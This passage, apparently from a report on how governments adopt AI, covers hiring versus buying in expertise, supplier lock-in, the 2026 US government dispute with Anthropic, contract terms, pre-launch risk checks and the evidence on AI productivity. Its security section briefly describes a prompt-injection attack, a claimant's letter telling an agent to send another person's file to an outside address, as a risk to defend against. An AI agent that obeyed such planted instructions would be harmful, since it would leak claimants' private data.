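| Hire specialists | A high salary every year | Months to recruit, then time to learn the service | On a few individuals |
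| Share a central team | Lower, because several bodies split it | Fast if the team is free, slow if there is a queue | On another public body's priorities |
| Buy in | High per day, but it ends with the contract | Weeks under an existing contract, months with a new tender | On the supplier, and it grows with time |

Whether to hire staff or use a supplier often depends on how long the work will last. If a consultant costs US$1,500 a day and an employee costs US$150,000 a year in total (invented figures), the two cost the same at 100 days of work a year. Connecting the office to the tax register is a one-time job that might take 60 days, so a consultant is cheaper. Maintaining the connection is ongoing work, so the office should have its own staff for it.

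A central team suits work that each body needs only occasionally. If 20 offices each need an engineer one day a week, none has enough work to justify hiring one, but a team of four can serve them all. The team will struggle when all 20 need help at once, for example because the tax office has changed its data format.

France combines sharing and hiring. According to the OECD, its ALLiaNCE incubator gives government bodies guidance and an average of about EUR 100,000 per project to bring in specialists. It incubated eight AI products in 2024. A Danish fund spent about EUR 26 million on 40 AI projects, or roughly EUR 650,000 each, but that money was meant to cover the development of whole projects, not just talent.

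The benefits office could reasonably train everyone to use the tools and have its own experienced officers redesign services and supervise AI agents. It could get engineers and specialist buyers from a central team, and pay a supplier for software development with a clear end.

### How a customer gets stuck

Three-quarters of government respondents told KPMG they planned to expand their technology partnerships, compared with 90 percent across all industries. Many will do so without much help, because only 21 of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey give public bodies central support for buying AI. KPMG's government edition lists technology sourcing among the areas where governments are falling behind.

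An inexperienced buyer risks *lock-in*, where changing suppliers would cost so much that the customer stays even when the service is poor or the price goes up. Lock-in builds gradually as the benefits office connects a supplier's model to its registers, adjusts hundreds of prompts to work with that model, gets security approval for it and teaches staff what to watch out for. Each step makes the system more useful, but the office would have to repeat most of them with a new supplier.

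Low introductory prices can speed this up. US civilian agencies could get Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for $1 per user until the end of October 2026. Under the new deal they pay for what they use, at a 40 percent discount and with no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). The research firm Forrester warns that under such pricing, a few heavy users can cause much of the cost. If the benefits office had paid $1 for each of its 2,000 staff, and 500 regular users then each used $10 worth a month, its bill would rise from $2,000 to $60,000 a year. That might still be a good price, but the office should have worked it out before its staff relied on the tool.

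### When US agencies had to stop using Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered the US government to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a national security risk, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic and the Pentagon had been arguing over a military contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on software it could use for "all lawful purposes", Vincent reports.

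Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the products that US forces were using in operations in Iran (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On 10 September, two weeks after the deadline, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) dates the final removal to more than a month after the deadline and calls the delay unexplained.

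According to Scientific American, such a move is difficult because staff have to remove each integration separately, and the replacement must pass strict security reviews before it can be used in a classified system. Staff must also learn the new model's weaknesses, since every model fails in its own way.

Officials and suppliers say the change went well. Michael said it had "been great" and that soldiers liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better. The technology chief of Palantir, whose Maven system had to switch models, said there was no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to say so, since Michael was a party to the dispute and Palantir sells to the Pentagon. Better evidence is that an organization with a direct order, plenty of money and several willing replacements still needed seven months to switch.

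Many civilian agencies began halting their use of Claude almost at once, but Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended the government's measures while the case went on. On 27 August she ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech and that the government had denied the company proper notice, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). She added that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier. She ruled for the government on some claims, including those against agencies that had not acted on the ban.

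Lin had called the measures in her case "illegal and baseless", but the Pentagon had also used a second law against Anthropic. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 on 25 September that the department could keep excluding Claude from its systems and from defense work under that law. The majority found that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security tasks.

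By late October 2026, the Pentagon had replaced Claude, while civilian agencies could buy it at a discount under the new agreement. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) says that about 500 federal, state and local organizations use Claude and that its use in federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year. These figures come from the seller, but they don't suggest that the ban drove civilian customers away permanently.

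A manager would have struggled to plan around the government's conflicting signals. In early September, the Commerce Secretary indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", while Michael said the designation still stood, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

Customers also lost access that June after the government put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both for all its customers, according to DiMolfetta's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions some weeks later, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). An office that used one of these models and kept the other as its backup would have lost both on the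 same day.

### What to put in the contract

According to the OECD, governments without good buying support may sign contracts that leave out data rights, audits, monitoring, changes to the model and arrangements for leaving. The benefits office could ask for terms like these:

| Risk | Contract term |
|---|---|
| The supplier keeps what the office has built | The office owns its data, prompts, test cases and logs, and can export them in a common format |
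| The model changes or disappears | Six months' notice, with the old version available while the office tests the new one |
| The price jumps | A cap on increases and a monthly spending limit |
| The supplier forbids a use the office needs | An agreed list of permitted and forbidden uses before signing |
| Nobody can explain a wrong decision | Access to records of what the system did, and a right to audit it |
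| Leaving takes too long | Help with the handover for a fixed period at a fixed price |

The office may have to pay more for some of these terms, and a small office may not get them from a very large supplier. Model clauses for use across government would help, because suppliers care more about losing a whole government than about losing one office.

No contract clause would have kept Claude available after the president's order or the export controls, so the office needs a technical way to switch suppliers. If ten of its tools each connect directly to one supplier's model, it has to rebuild ten connections to switch. If they all go through one gateway that the office controls, it changes one connection, though it still has to test all ten tools. It could run the same 500 old claims through a second supplier's model every few months to learn in advance what would go wrong. It also needs enough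 clerks who can still process urgent claims by hand.

Michael drew a similar conclusion and called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, regardless of any dispute. But a second supplier requires a second security approval and more testing. That is probably worth the money for software that decides who gets paid, but probably not for software that drafts staff notices, because people can write those themselves for a few weeks.

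An office can also reduce its dependence on a supplier by using open-weight models, which it can download and run itself, because the supplier can't switch off a copy the office already has. But the office then needs suitable machines and the engineers it was already short of. Only 13 of the 36 national governments told the OECD that they use specialized AI chips, though a government can also rent them through a cloud provider.

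### KPMG's advice to find partners

"Partner for transformation" is the first of KPMG's five recommendations, and KPMG sells the kind of help it recommends. It gave similar advice in a 2024 report, which listed "partner for capabilities" as an action in at least three of its five chapters and used KPMG's own work for UK public bodies as examples.

KPMG's 2026 advice to partner with suppliers is partly right. Few benefits offices could build a language model or should try, and an outside engineer who has connected ten registers will probably connect another faster than a beginner would. In 2024 KPMG also said that governments need to build skills in-house, and it suggested open-source systems to avoid lock-in. The 2026 advice leaves out both points.

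The OECD, which doesn't stand to win consulting contracts from this advice, also wants governments to work with outside partners, but says they should outsource selectively and keep enough skill to govern the technology themselves. I think this condition matters more than the number of partnerships. A government body that can't judge a supplier's work can't tell whether it needs more of it, and the supplier has an interest in selling more.

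The benefits office could write the condition into the contract. Before the last payment, its own staff would have to run the system for a month, fix a fault the supplier has planted and move one tool to a different model, all without help. If they couldn't, the supplier would have to train them further before receiving that payment.

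## Checking security and risk before and after launch

A system that the office's own staff can run and repair may still be unsafe for routine use. When the benefits office tested its claim-checking software on 5,000 old claims, wrong answers hurt nobody. If the software then decided 400,000 new claims a year and got 1 percent wrong, 4,000 people a year would receive too little, too much or nothing.

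The trial may miss rarer faults altogether. If a fault affects one claim in 5,000, the chance that a random sample of 5,000 claims contains no such case is

(1 − 1/5,000)^5,000 ≈ 37 percent

In production, the same fault would affect about 80 claimants a year. The trial is even less likely to reveal the fault if the people it affects are missing from the sample, like the 300 whose incomplete claims the analyst dropped.

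Software repeats a mistake in every similar case, while different clerks make different mistakes. If the software reads weekly wages as monthly ones, it will do so for everyone paid weekly until someone finds the cause.

The live system also exposes more data, since it can look up any of a million people in three registers, while the trial used an export of 5,000 files. An AI agent gives attackers a new way in because it reads text from strangers. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody could write a letter telling the agent to send another claimant's file to a certain address. If the agent can open every file and send email, one such letter may be enough to leak the file. Limiting the agent's access to the letter writer's own file keeps the damage small.

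### What governments told KPMG about security and risk

Only 38 percent of KPMG's government respondents called their cybersecurity mature, and 64 percent planned to spend more on it in the coming year.

KPMG also asked governments how far they had got in adopting cybersecurity technology. It writes that 47 percent call this technology "fully scaled" today and that 77 percent expect to reach that point within a year. Its chart contradicts this by showing that each figure combines two answers.

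| Answer about cybersecurity | Today | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fully scaled and continually evolving | 21% | 51% |
| On track with scaling up | 26% | 26% |
| The two together | 47% | 77% |
| Funded and supported, but hitting blocks | 21% | 12% |

About 24 of the 115 respondents had fully scaled their security technology, not 54. The expected rise of 30 points in a year deserves the same caution as the AI forecast. If security falls behind schedule and AI does not, some governments will run AI at scale without the protection they planned.

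Respondents also ranked the AI risks that most concerned their organizations. KPMG's chart most likely shows deepfakes and other synthetic content first, with 13 percent. Regulatory risks and cyberattacks followed with 11 percent each, then biased responses and unreliable data with 9 percent each. When respondents looked two years ahead, spiraling cost came first with 11 percent. The shares add up to about 100, so each is probably the percentage of respondents who chose that risk as their top concern. If so, 13 percent is only 15 people, which is too few for the exact order to mean much.

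Only 6 percent of respondents ranked errors or hallucinations first among 13 risks, and only 5 percent ranked erosion of human oversight first, though these risks matter most when software decides claims. People can worry about a risk without ranking it first, but an office that followed this ranking would prepare for forged documents before it prepared for wrong decisions by its own software.

### Seven checks in order

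The office can limit these risks by classifying and assessing the use, deciding who can overrule the AI, telling the people affected, monitoring and auditing the system, and stopping it if it fails. The OECD surveyed 36 countries about several of these safeguards, and some governments have added rules since the survey period ended in 2024.

The office classifies each use by what happens to a person when the software is wrong. A missorted letter delays a reply by a few days, but a wrongful refusal can leave someone unable to pay the rent. The same language model could do both jobs, so the office has to classify each use separately. It should also look at what staff do with the output. If officers accept 99 percent of the software's recommendations, calling it "decision support" understates its influence.

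The assessment before launch should include a test on realistic cases, including incomplete ones, and a written account of who could be harmed. Someone who didn't build the system should review it. Fourteen of the 36 countries require a risk assessment before deployment. The OECD suggests that such checks are relatively common because governments can add them to existing approval and purchasing procedures. Australia tested a draft assessment with 21 volunteer agencies in late 2024 and made the assessment compulsory for certain uses a year later.

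Security needs its own review, and the office should find out who paid for any security certificate a supplier provides. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) reports that the US government relies on outside assessors to verify cloud companies' security claims, but that those companies pay the assessors.

Somebody must also have the power to overrule the software. Twelve countries have internal committees that review AI use, but the OECD notes that their effect depends on whether they can make or enforce decisions or only give advice. A committee can block a launch, but an officer must also be able to reverse a single refusal. An officer who receives 400 refusals a day has about a minute for each, so she can only sign them without checking them.

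Some officials think agencies no longer have the resources for this kind of review. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff and resource cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let agents work alone only with minimal privileges, a good risk management framework and continuous monitoring of networks and tools. That could be sensible for sorting letters, but network monitoring mainly protects the agency and wouldn't reveal that an agent had refused a valid claim.

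Six countries keep a public register of the algorithms their governments use. The Dutch register lists over 1,300 and the British one 131. Registers help journalists and researchers, but a claimant is more likely to read her decision letter. The letter should state that software was involved, which records it used and how to ask for a person to review the decision. Only eight countries have a way for citizens to give feedback or complain about government AI. Even in those countries, complaints will understate the number of wrong decisions. If one in 20 of the 4,000 people with wrong decisions appealed, the office would learn of only 200 cases.

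Monitoring therefore has to cover results as well as data. The office could track refusals by type of claimant, successful appeals and how often officers overrule the software. This requires someone to choose the measures and collect reliable figures. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), had no performance measures for its chatbots and live chat, and its data on the chatbots was unreliable, as its inspector general found, according to Bramwell, in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*

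Eleven countries audit AI systems after deployment. In an audit, someone outside the team checks a random sample of decisions by hand. If 1 percent of decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong decision. The OECD warns against "audit washing", meaning audits that create false confidence. An auditor who only confirms that the right forms exist could approve a system that wrongly refuses people.

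Besides its limit for bad data, the office should set the rate of wrong decisions at which it will stop the software. Before launch, it should also practice working without the software and name the person who can switch it off. If it leaves this until something goes wrong, the staff who depend on the software will be arguing about the limit while claimants wait.

### How Canada's score sets the duties

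Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they deploy an automated decision system, and they publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire about matters such as the people affected, the data and how easily the department could reverse a decision. The answers produce a risk score, which determines the department's duties under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The table lists some of these duties as of early 2025.

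| Level | Risk score, share of maximum | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | up to 25% | The software | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | The software | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | A human | The head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | A human | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Systems at level II and above need review by outside experts. Departments earn points for safeguards, and a department that earns at least 80 percent of those points can deduct 15 percent from its risk score. Suppose the claim-checking software scores 55 percent, which puts it at level III, where an officer has to make each final decision. With the deduction, its score falls below 50 percent, and the software may make final decisions without an officer.

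The score makes duties predictable, since two departments that give the same answers get the same duties. However, each department answers the questions about its own project and may prefer a low score. Publication offers some protection because outsiders who know enough about the system can challenge the answers.

### The US rules for high-impact AI

US agencies use one threshold instead of a score. OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. This includes decisions about access to important government services, so software that decides benefit claims would normally qualify, even with human oversight.

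For each high-impact use, agencies must:

- test the system before deployment
- complete an impact assessment, which includes an independent review and the signature of the official who accepts the risk
- monitor performance and harm
- train the people who operate the system
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate

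Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices. They had to safely stop any high-impact use that didn't comply.

The full set of duties does not always apply. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, review it every year and normally publish a summary. Some uses, including many in law enforcement, are high-impact by default, but an agency can decide that a particular use isn't if it documents why.

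Full compliance with OMB's guidance would still leave some privacy risks uncovered. The Government Accountability Office found that the guidance fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified, according to HSToday's *GAO: Gaps in Federal AI Privacy Guidance Prompt Call for OMB Action*.

### How far agencies had complied by late 2026

GovExec reports that agencies labeled 445 of the 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a count of OMB's data, shows how many had safeguards.

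| Safeguard for the 445 high-impact uses | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

An empty field doesn't prove that an agency skipped the work. Many of the 445 uses were not yet in operation, so their safeguards weren't due. Veterans Affairs, for example, had 90 deployed high-impact uses when it updated its list in April, which suggests that about 125 of its 215 were at other stages. But those 125 would explain well under half of the blanks. OMB's file dates from April, so the count also leaves out any later progress.

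Around the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for all 90 deployed uses and had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not posted updates or responded.

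An agency can also comply by removing a tool's high-impact label. The Department of Energy decided that two Copilot tools were no longer high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. The Department of Health and Human Services had four uses in the higher-risk category in 2024 and labeled none of them high-impact in its 2025 inventory, according to FedScoop. Some of these changes may be right, since a general writing assistant is rarely used to make decisions. But the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses, and its inspector general told it in September that it needed better classifications for them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

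The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) updated its AI inventory in July, more than three months late. DHS listed more than 50 high-impact uses and generally filled in the safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). But it removed the high-impact label from a border identity app without giving a reason and erased the safeguard details it had published for the app. Another tool, a license plate reader, had been operational since September 2025, but Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, moved it back to "pilot", where the full duties don't apply, and deleted its safeguard details.

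FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that DHS then let its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including bans on particular uses, under a directive that took effect in September. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected to this power: "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

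The IRS's inspector general examined five AI use cases and found no testing documentation for four of them, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). Staff said they had checked the data but had not made documentation a priority. The IRS promised impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

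The public record doesn't show how many of the 445 uses met the rules by late 2026. Some agencies completed the required work, some were late, and others relabeled uses so that fewer rules applied. An agency may also say it checked a system but have no documents to prove it, as happened at the IRS.

### A flawed match at the IRS

The IRS had also agreed to give ICE taxpayers' addresses for immigration enforcement. ICE asked about more than 1.2 million people, and the IRS supplied last-known addresses for about 47,000, according to the Associated Press article *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal*. The inspector general concluded that the automated matching process was flawed. Inconsistent formatting in ICE's data led to questionable matches, and the process labeled some incomplete or inaccurate addresses as valid.

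The Associated Press describes automated matching and doesn't call it AI, but an AI system using the same records would face the same problem. Even a 2 percent error rate across the 47,000 matches would mean 940 cases in which the IRS might have disclosed a stranger's address or sent officers to the wrong home.

The IRS seems not to have checked the incoming addresses effectively. It could have compared a few hundred requests with its records by hand before releasing any data. Staff would probably have found inconsistent formats within a day, and they could have rejected incomplete addresses until ICE corrected them.

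### Do checks slow adoption?

Checks take time, and some people in government and consulting think there are too many. Leigh Harris, a KPMG partner in Canada, says "take zero risk and you get zero progress", though she also wants confidence in security. Vought's memorandum tells agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and keep requirements to the minimum necessary. The OECD warns that strict safeguards can stall innovation when an organization lacks the skills and money to carry them out. A small agency with one data scientist might spend months on an assessment that a large agency could finish in weeks.

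Some agencies are trying to reduce the burden by narrowing the category of risky uses. In August, the US government's personnel office said that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). That will speed up the adoption of hiring tools, but agencies will no longer have to run the checks that might reveal bias in them.

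An AI tool launched without checks may have to be withdrawn later. The Department of Labor had to pause or end uses that fell short of the standards, and any staff who relied on them had to go back to other methods. ICE retired a résumé-screening tool within about six months of deploying it, though this is weaker evidence because its reasons aren't public. The Federation of American Scientists says risk assessments, inventories and ways to seek redress are especially important for trust in government AI.

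US agencies also had more warning than the 365 days they were given. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that many of the requirements date from March 2024, under the previous administration. An agency that built them into its projects at that time would have had little left to do in April 2026.

Whether a check is worth the delay depends on how much harm a failure would do. Suppose the claim-checking software would save 300 staff hours a week, so a six-week assessment delays 1,800 hours of savings. If the office launches with a serious fault and has to redo 4,000 decisions at three hours each, it loses 12,000 hours. The assessment saves staff time overall if it lowers the chance of such a failure by more than 15 percentage points (1,800 / 12,000). For letter sorting, where repairing a failure might take 600 hours, six weeks would be too long and a two-day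 test would make more sense. These figures count only staff time, and including the harm to claimants would justify a longer assessment of the claims software, even if it prevented fewer failures.

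## Measuring whether the AI is worth its cost

Comparing a six-week assessment with 300 saved staff hours a week makes sense only if those hours are really saved, and few governments have checked such savings. In the OECD's survey, only 10 of 36 countries reported any study of what a government AI use case achieved, and that count includes forecasts. Half of the 36 said they adopt AI on evidence of potential savings. At least eight of those 18 reported no impact study of their own, so they must have relied on other evidence.

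KPMG's top adoption stage requires returns across several use cases, so a government that can't show a benefit doesn't strictly belong there. In the UK, only 8 percent of AI projects showed measurable benefits and 16 percent showed forecast costs, according to government figures that the OECD cites. Some of the other projects may have helped a great deal without anyone recording it.

### Why benefits are hard to show in public services

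A benefits office has no sales to show whether its software is worth the cost, and its accounts can be misleading. If the software wrongly refuses 1,000 people, the office spends less that year, while paying everyone correctly a week sooner barely changes the accounts. The benefit is easier to measure in tax offices because they collect money. The OECD reports that Austria's finance ministry gained about EUR 185 million in extra tax in 2023 from software that analyzed 6.5 million cases. Measuring the software's contribution would still require an estimate of how much inspectors would have found without it.

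Saved time is just as hard to value. Suppose a clerk saves 20 minutes a day, two minutes at a time. She may answer another letter, check a claim more carefully or take a longer break. The office saves money only if it avoids overtime or leaves a vacancy unfilled. Claimants gain only if the office finishes more claims or gets more of them right. If every claim waits nine days for a medical assessor, halving the time spent drafting the decision will hardly shorten the claimant's total wait.

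The office may not have measured quality before it introduced the AI. It probably knows how many claims it decided last year but not how many it got wrong. To work out that figure later, it would have to pull old files and check them by hand.

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries in March 2025. Of those who had used generative AI, 79 percent said it made them more productive, but only 29 percent said it had raised what their employer expected of them. This could mean that workers keep much of the time they save, though they may also be producing more without anyone raising their targets. The respondents came from an online panel and don't represent the whole public sector. Earlier technology also gives some reason for caution, since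 UK public service productivity grew by only 0.2 percent a year from 1997 to 2019, despite two decades of digital programs.

### What KPMG found about investment and returns

KPMG's government edition reports "a direct correlation between investment levels and financial returns". Governments that invested between US$50 million and US$100 million a year in digital technology reported the highest returns, and those that invested less than US$10 million reported the lowest. KPMG's main report, which covers eight industries, says that "higher investment does not guarantee better returns". Both statements can be true because a correlation can have exceptions and the two reports cover different groups, but neither statement helps much with a decision about AI.

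Both concern digital technology in general. Fifty-five percent of the government respondents said that at least 40 percent of their financial value came from core systems such as cloud infrastructure. A ministry could report excellent returns from replacing its payroll system, with no contribution from AI.

If returns are measured in money, larger budgets would also go with larger returns simply because of an organization's size. A tool that saves US$1,000 per employee saves US$1 million in an agency of 1,000 people and US$50 million in a ministry of 50,000. The ministry needs a bigger budget to buy the tool, even if it works no better there. The ministry's spending could even be worse value. Suppose the agency spends US$5 million on technology and gains US$10 million, while the ministry spends US$80 million and gains US$96 million. The ministry gains almost ten times as much but gets back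 only US$1.20 per dollar spent, compared with US$2 for the agency.

KPMG doesn't state whether it compared returns as amounts or ratios, and its result is odd either way. More than a third of the government respondents spend over US$100 million. If the figures are amounts, they gained less than governments with smaller budgets. If the figures are ratios, returns rise with investment and then fall, which is not a direct correlation. The group spending below US$10 million also seems to contain only 11 or 12 people, judging by the chart.

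The underlying estimates are rough because respondents chose from broad bands. Someone who chose US$50–100 million for investment and US$100–250 million for value could have a return of anywhere from one times the investment (100 / 100) to five times (250 / 50). KPMG puts the average return at two times the investment across industries and 3.6 times for smaller organizations. Both fall within that one respondent's range. Averaging many responses reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if most people overestimate.

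In the main report, KPMG also advises readers to emulate its "high performers", the 5 percent of respondents whose average return was 4.5 times their investment. But KPMG picked this group partly because they reported returns of at least two times their investment, so their average was bound to be high. Some may have qualified through luck or generous estimates.

KPMG reports that 74 percent of organizations get business value from their AI use cases. That figure equals the sum of the top two adoption stages, so it reflects how respondents described themselves rather than a separate measurement. In the same survey, 55 percent said they struggled to demonstrate AI's value to stakeholders. If both questions went to everyone, at least 29 percent reported both getting value from AI and struggling to demonstrate it.

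### Four evaluations of AI tools

Better evidence comes from governments that tested a particular tool. In late 2024, the UK government began testing Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The cross-government results are in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Two of the 12 participating organizations also published their own evaluations: the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial at Ireland's central bank.

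| Evaluation | Design | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | Users estimated their own savings | 7,115 answers, 20,000 licences | 26 minutes saved a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | Usage logs, diaries and a small observed test | 1,000 licences, 300 diaries, 11 people observed | Small time savings on most tasks, no robust evidence of higher productivity |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Survey of users and non-users, with statistical adjustment | 1,716 users, 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes saved a day |
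| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | Randomized trial | 143 staff | Document task 34% faster and 17% better; data task 12% worse and no faster |

The three British results overlap, so they aren't independent confirmations. All four trials used AI from 2024 or early 2025. Current tools are much more capable, so the results are a poor guide to what AI can do now, but the strengths and weaknesses of the trial designs still apply.

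### Asking users how much time they saved

Self-reports of time saved are cheap and quick to collect. The Government Digital Service asked users to choose a range, from less than five minutes a day to more than an hour, and averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. The average was 26 minutes a day, which it calculated would come to 13 working days over a year.

People are bad at estimating how long a task would have taken without the tool. Enthusiasts are also more likely to answer a survey about it. Only 2 percent of respondents had never used Copilot, while about 20 percent of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who didn't answer had saved nothing, the average saving across all 20,000 licences would be about 9 minutes. That is an extreme assumption, but the true figure is probably below 26 minutes. The government nevertheless called the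 methodology "robust" in a statement published by UK Parliament (2025).

The Department for Business and Trade improved on this by asking people to record each use in a diary for a week. It then subtracted time for results that people didn't use and for tasks they did only because they had Copilot. Generating an image, for example, seemed to save 1.5 hours before this correction and to add half an hour after it. Multiplying the corrected savings by the number of recorded uses gives roughly 25 minutes per diarist per working day, less than half the uncorrected figure.

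### Checking the logs

Logs record what people did, so they don't depend on memory. The Government Digital Service reported about 80 percent active use, counting anyone who had used Copilot at least once in 30 days. At the Department for Business and Trade, 64 percent of licence holders used it in an average week and 30 percent on an average working day. The average user took 1.14 actions a day.

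Few logged actions don't necessarily mean small time savings, because a single meeting summary saved 0.7 hours according to the diaries. Logs also can't show whether anyone read the summary. They are most useful for finding licences that nobody uses.

### Comparing users with non-users

The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed staff with and without Copilot. The licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, so users may have differed from non-users from the start. The estimated time saving stayed between 10 and 12 minutes when the evaluators adjusted for grade, age, type of job and other traits, but rose to 19 minutes when they also adjusted for interest in AI.

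The department's explanation is that people who are keen on AI spend longer on some tasks anyway, which hides part of the saving in a simple comparison. That is possible, but the surveys took place about five months into the trial, and using Copilot may itself have made people keener on AI. If so, adjusting for that interest could distort the estimate. Without measurements from before the trial, nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth.

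It is also unclear whether the 19 minutes are a total or an average per task. The department describes them as an average across eight routine tasks, and the three largest savings alone (26 minutes for searching, 25 for emails and 24 for summaries) add up to 75, so the figure appears to be an average per task. If so, the total for all eight would be about two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe when 27 percent of users said the assistant saved them less than 30 minutes.

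Of the users who answered a question about what they did with the time they saved, 89 percent said they spent it on other work. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, and a handful of colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. But it had collected little data on this because such gains weren't a key aim. The departments' conclusions differ partly because they asked different questions.

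### Before and after

Many of the most impressive figures compare a task before and after AI. The OECD reports that a Korean system for drafting requests for proposals (documents inviting companies to bid for a contract) cut preparation time by 70 percent. It also reports that Brazil's purchase-checking system, Alice, cut audit processing from 400 days to 8. Both figures appear to come from the bodies that run the systems, and the OECD gives no comparison group or method for either.

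A before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of other changes. If Korea introduced standard templates at the same time, they may explain part of the 70 percent. To test the figure, the government could randomly assign the next 400 requests to officials with and without the system. It should measure the time from the first draft to the published document, including corrections, and count how often bidders ask for clarification. The system also achieves 99.9 percent compliance with procurement rules, but that figure means little without the earlier rate and an independent check.

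For Brazil, evaluators would first need to check whether the 400 days and the 8 days cover the same steps for the same kind of audit, since an early warning about a suspicious tender takes less time than a full investigation of a finished contract. If they do, auditors could process a random half of new cases without Alice and compare the time taken and the number of problems confirmed in each half. The audits that Alice triggered in 2023 involved contracts worth EUR 4.15 billion, but that figure doesn't measure money saved.

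### Randomized trials

A randomized trial assigns the tool by chance, so enthusiasts end up in both groups and a difference in results is likely to come from the AI. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, explains the trade-off between laboratory experiments, which isolate a tool's effect under controlled conditions, and field experiments, which show how people behave in real work.

At the Central Bank of Ireland, Fitzpatrick and colleagues let staff choose between a document task and a data task, tested everyone without AI, and then randomly assigned some of them to use it. Graders didn't know who had used AI. On the document task, the AI group took 33 minutes on average, compared with 50 for the control group. The AI did well when the answer was in one section of a report and badly when staff had to combine information from several. People with low scores on the first test gained most.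 On the data task, the AI group scored lower, with 32.3 out of 40 compared with 36.5 for the control group.

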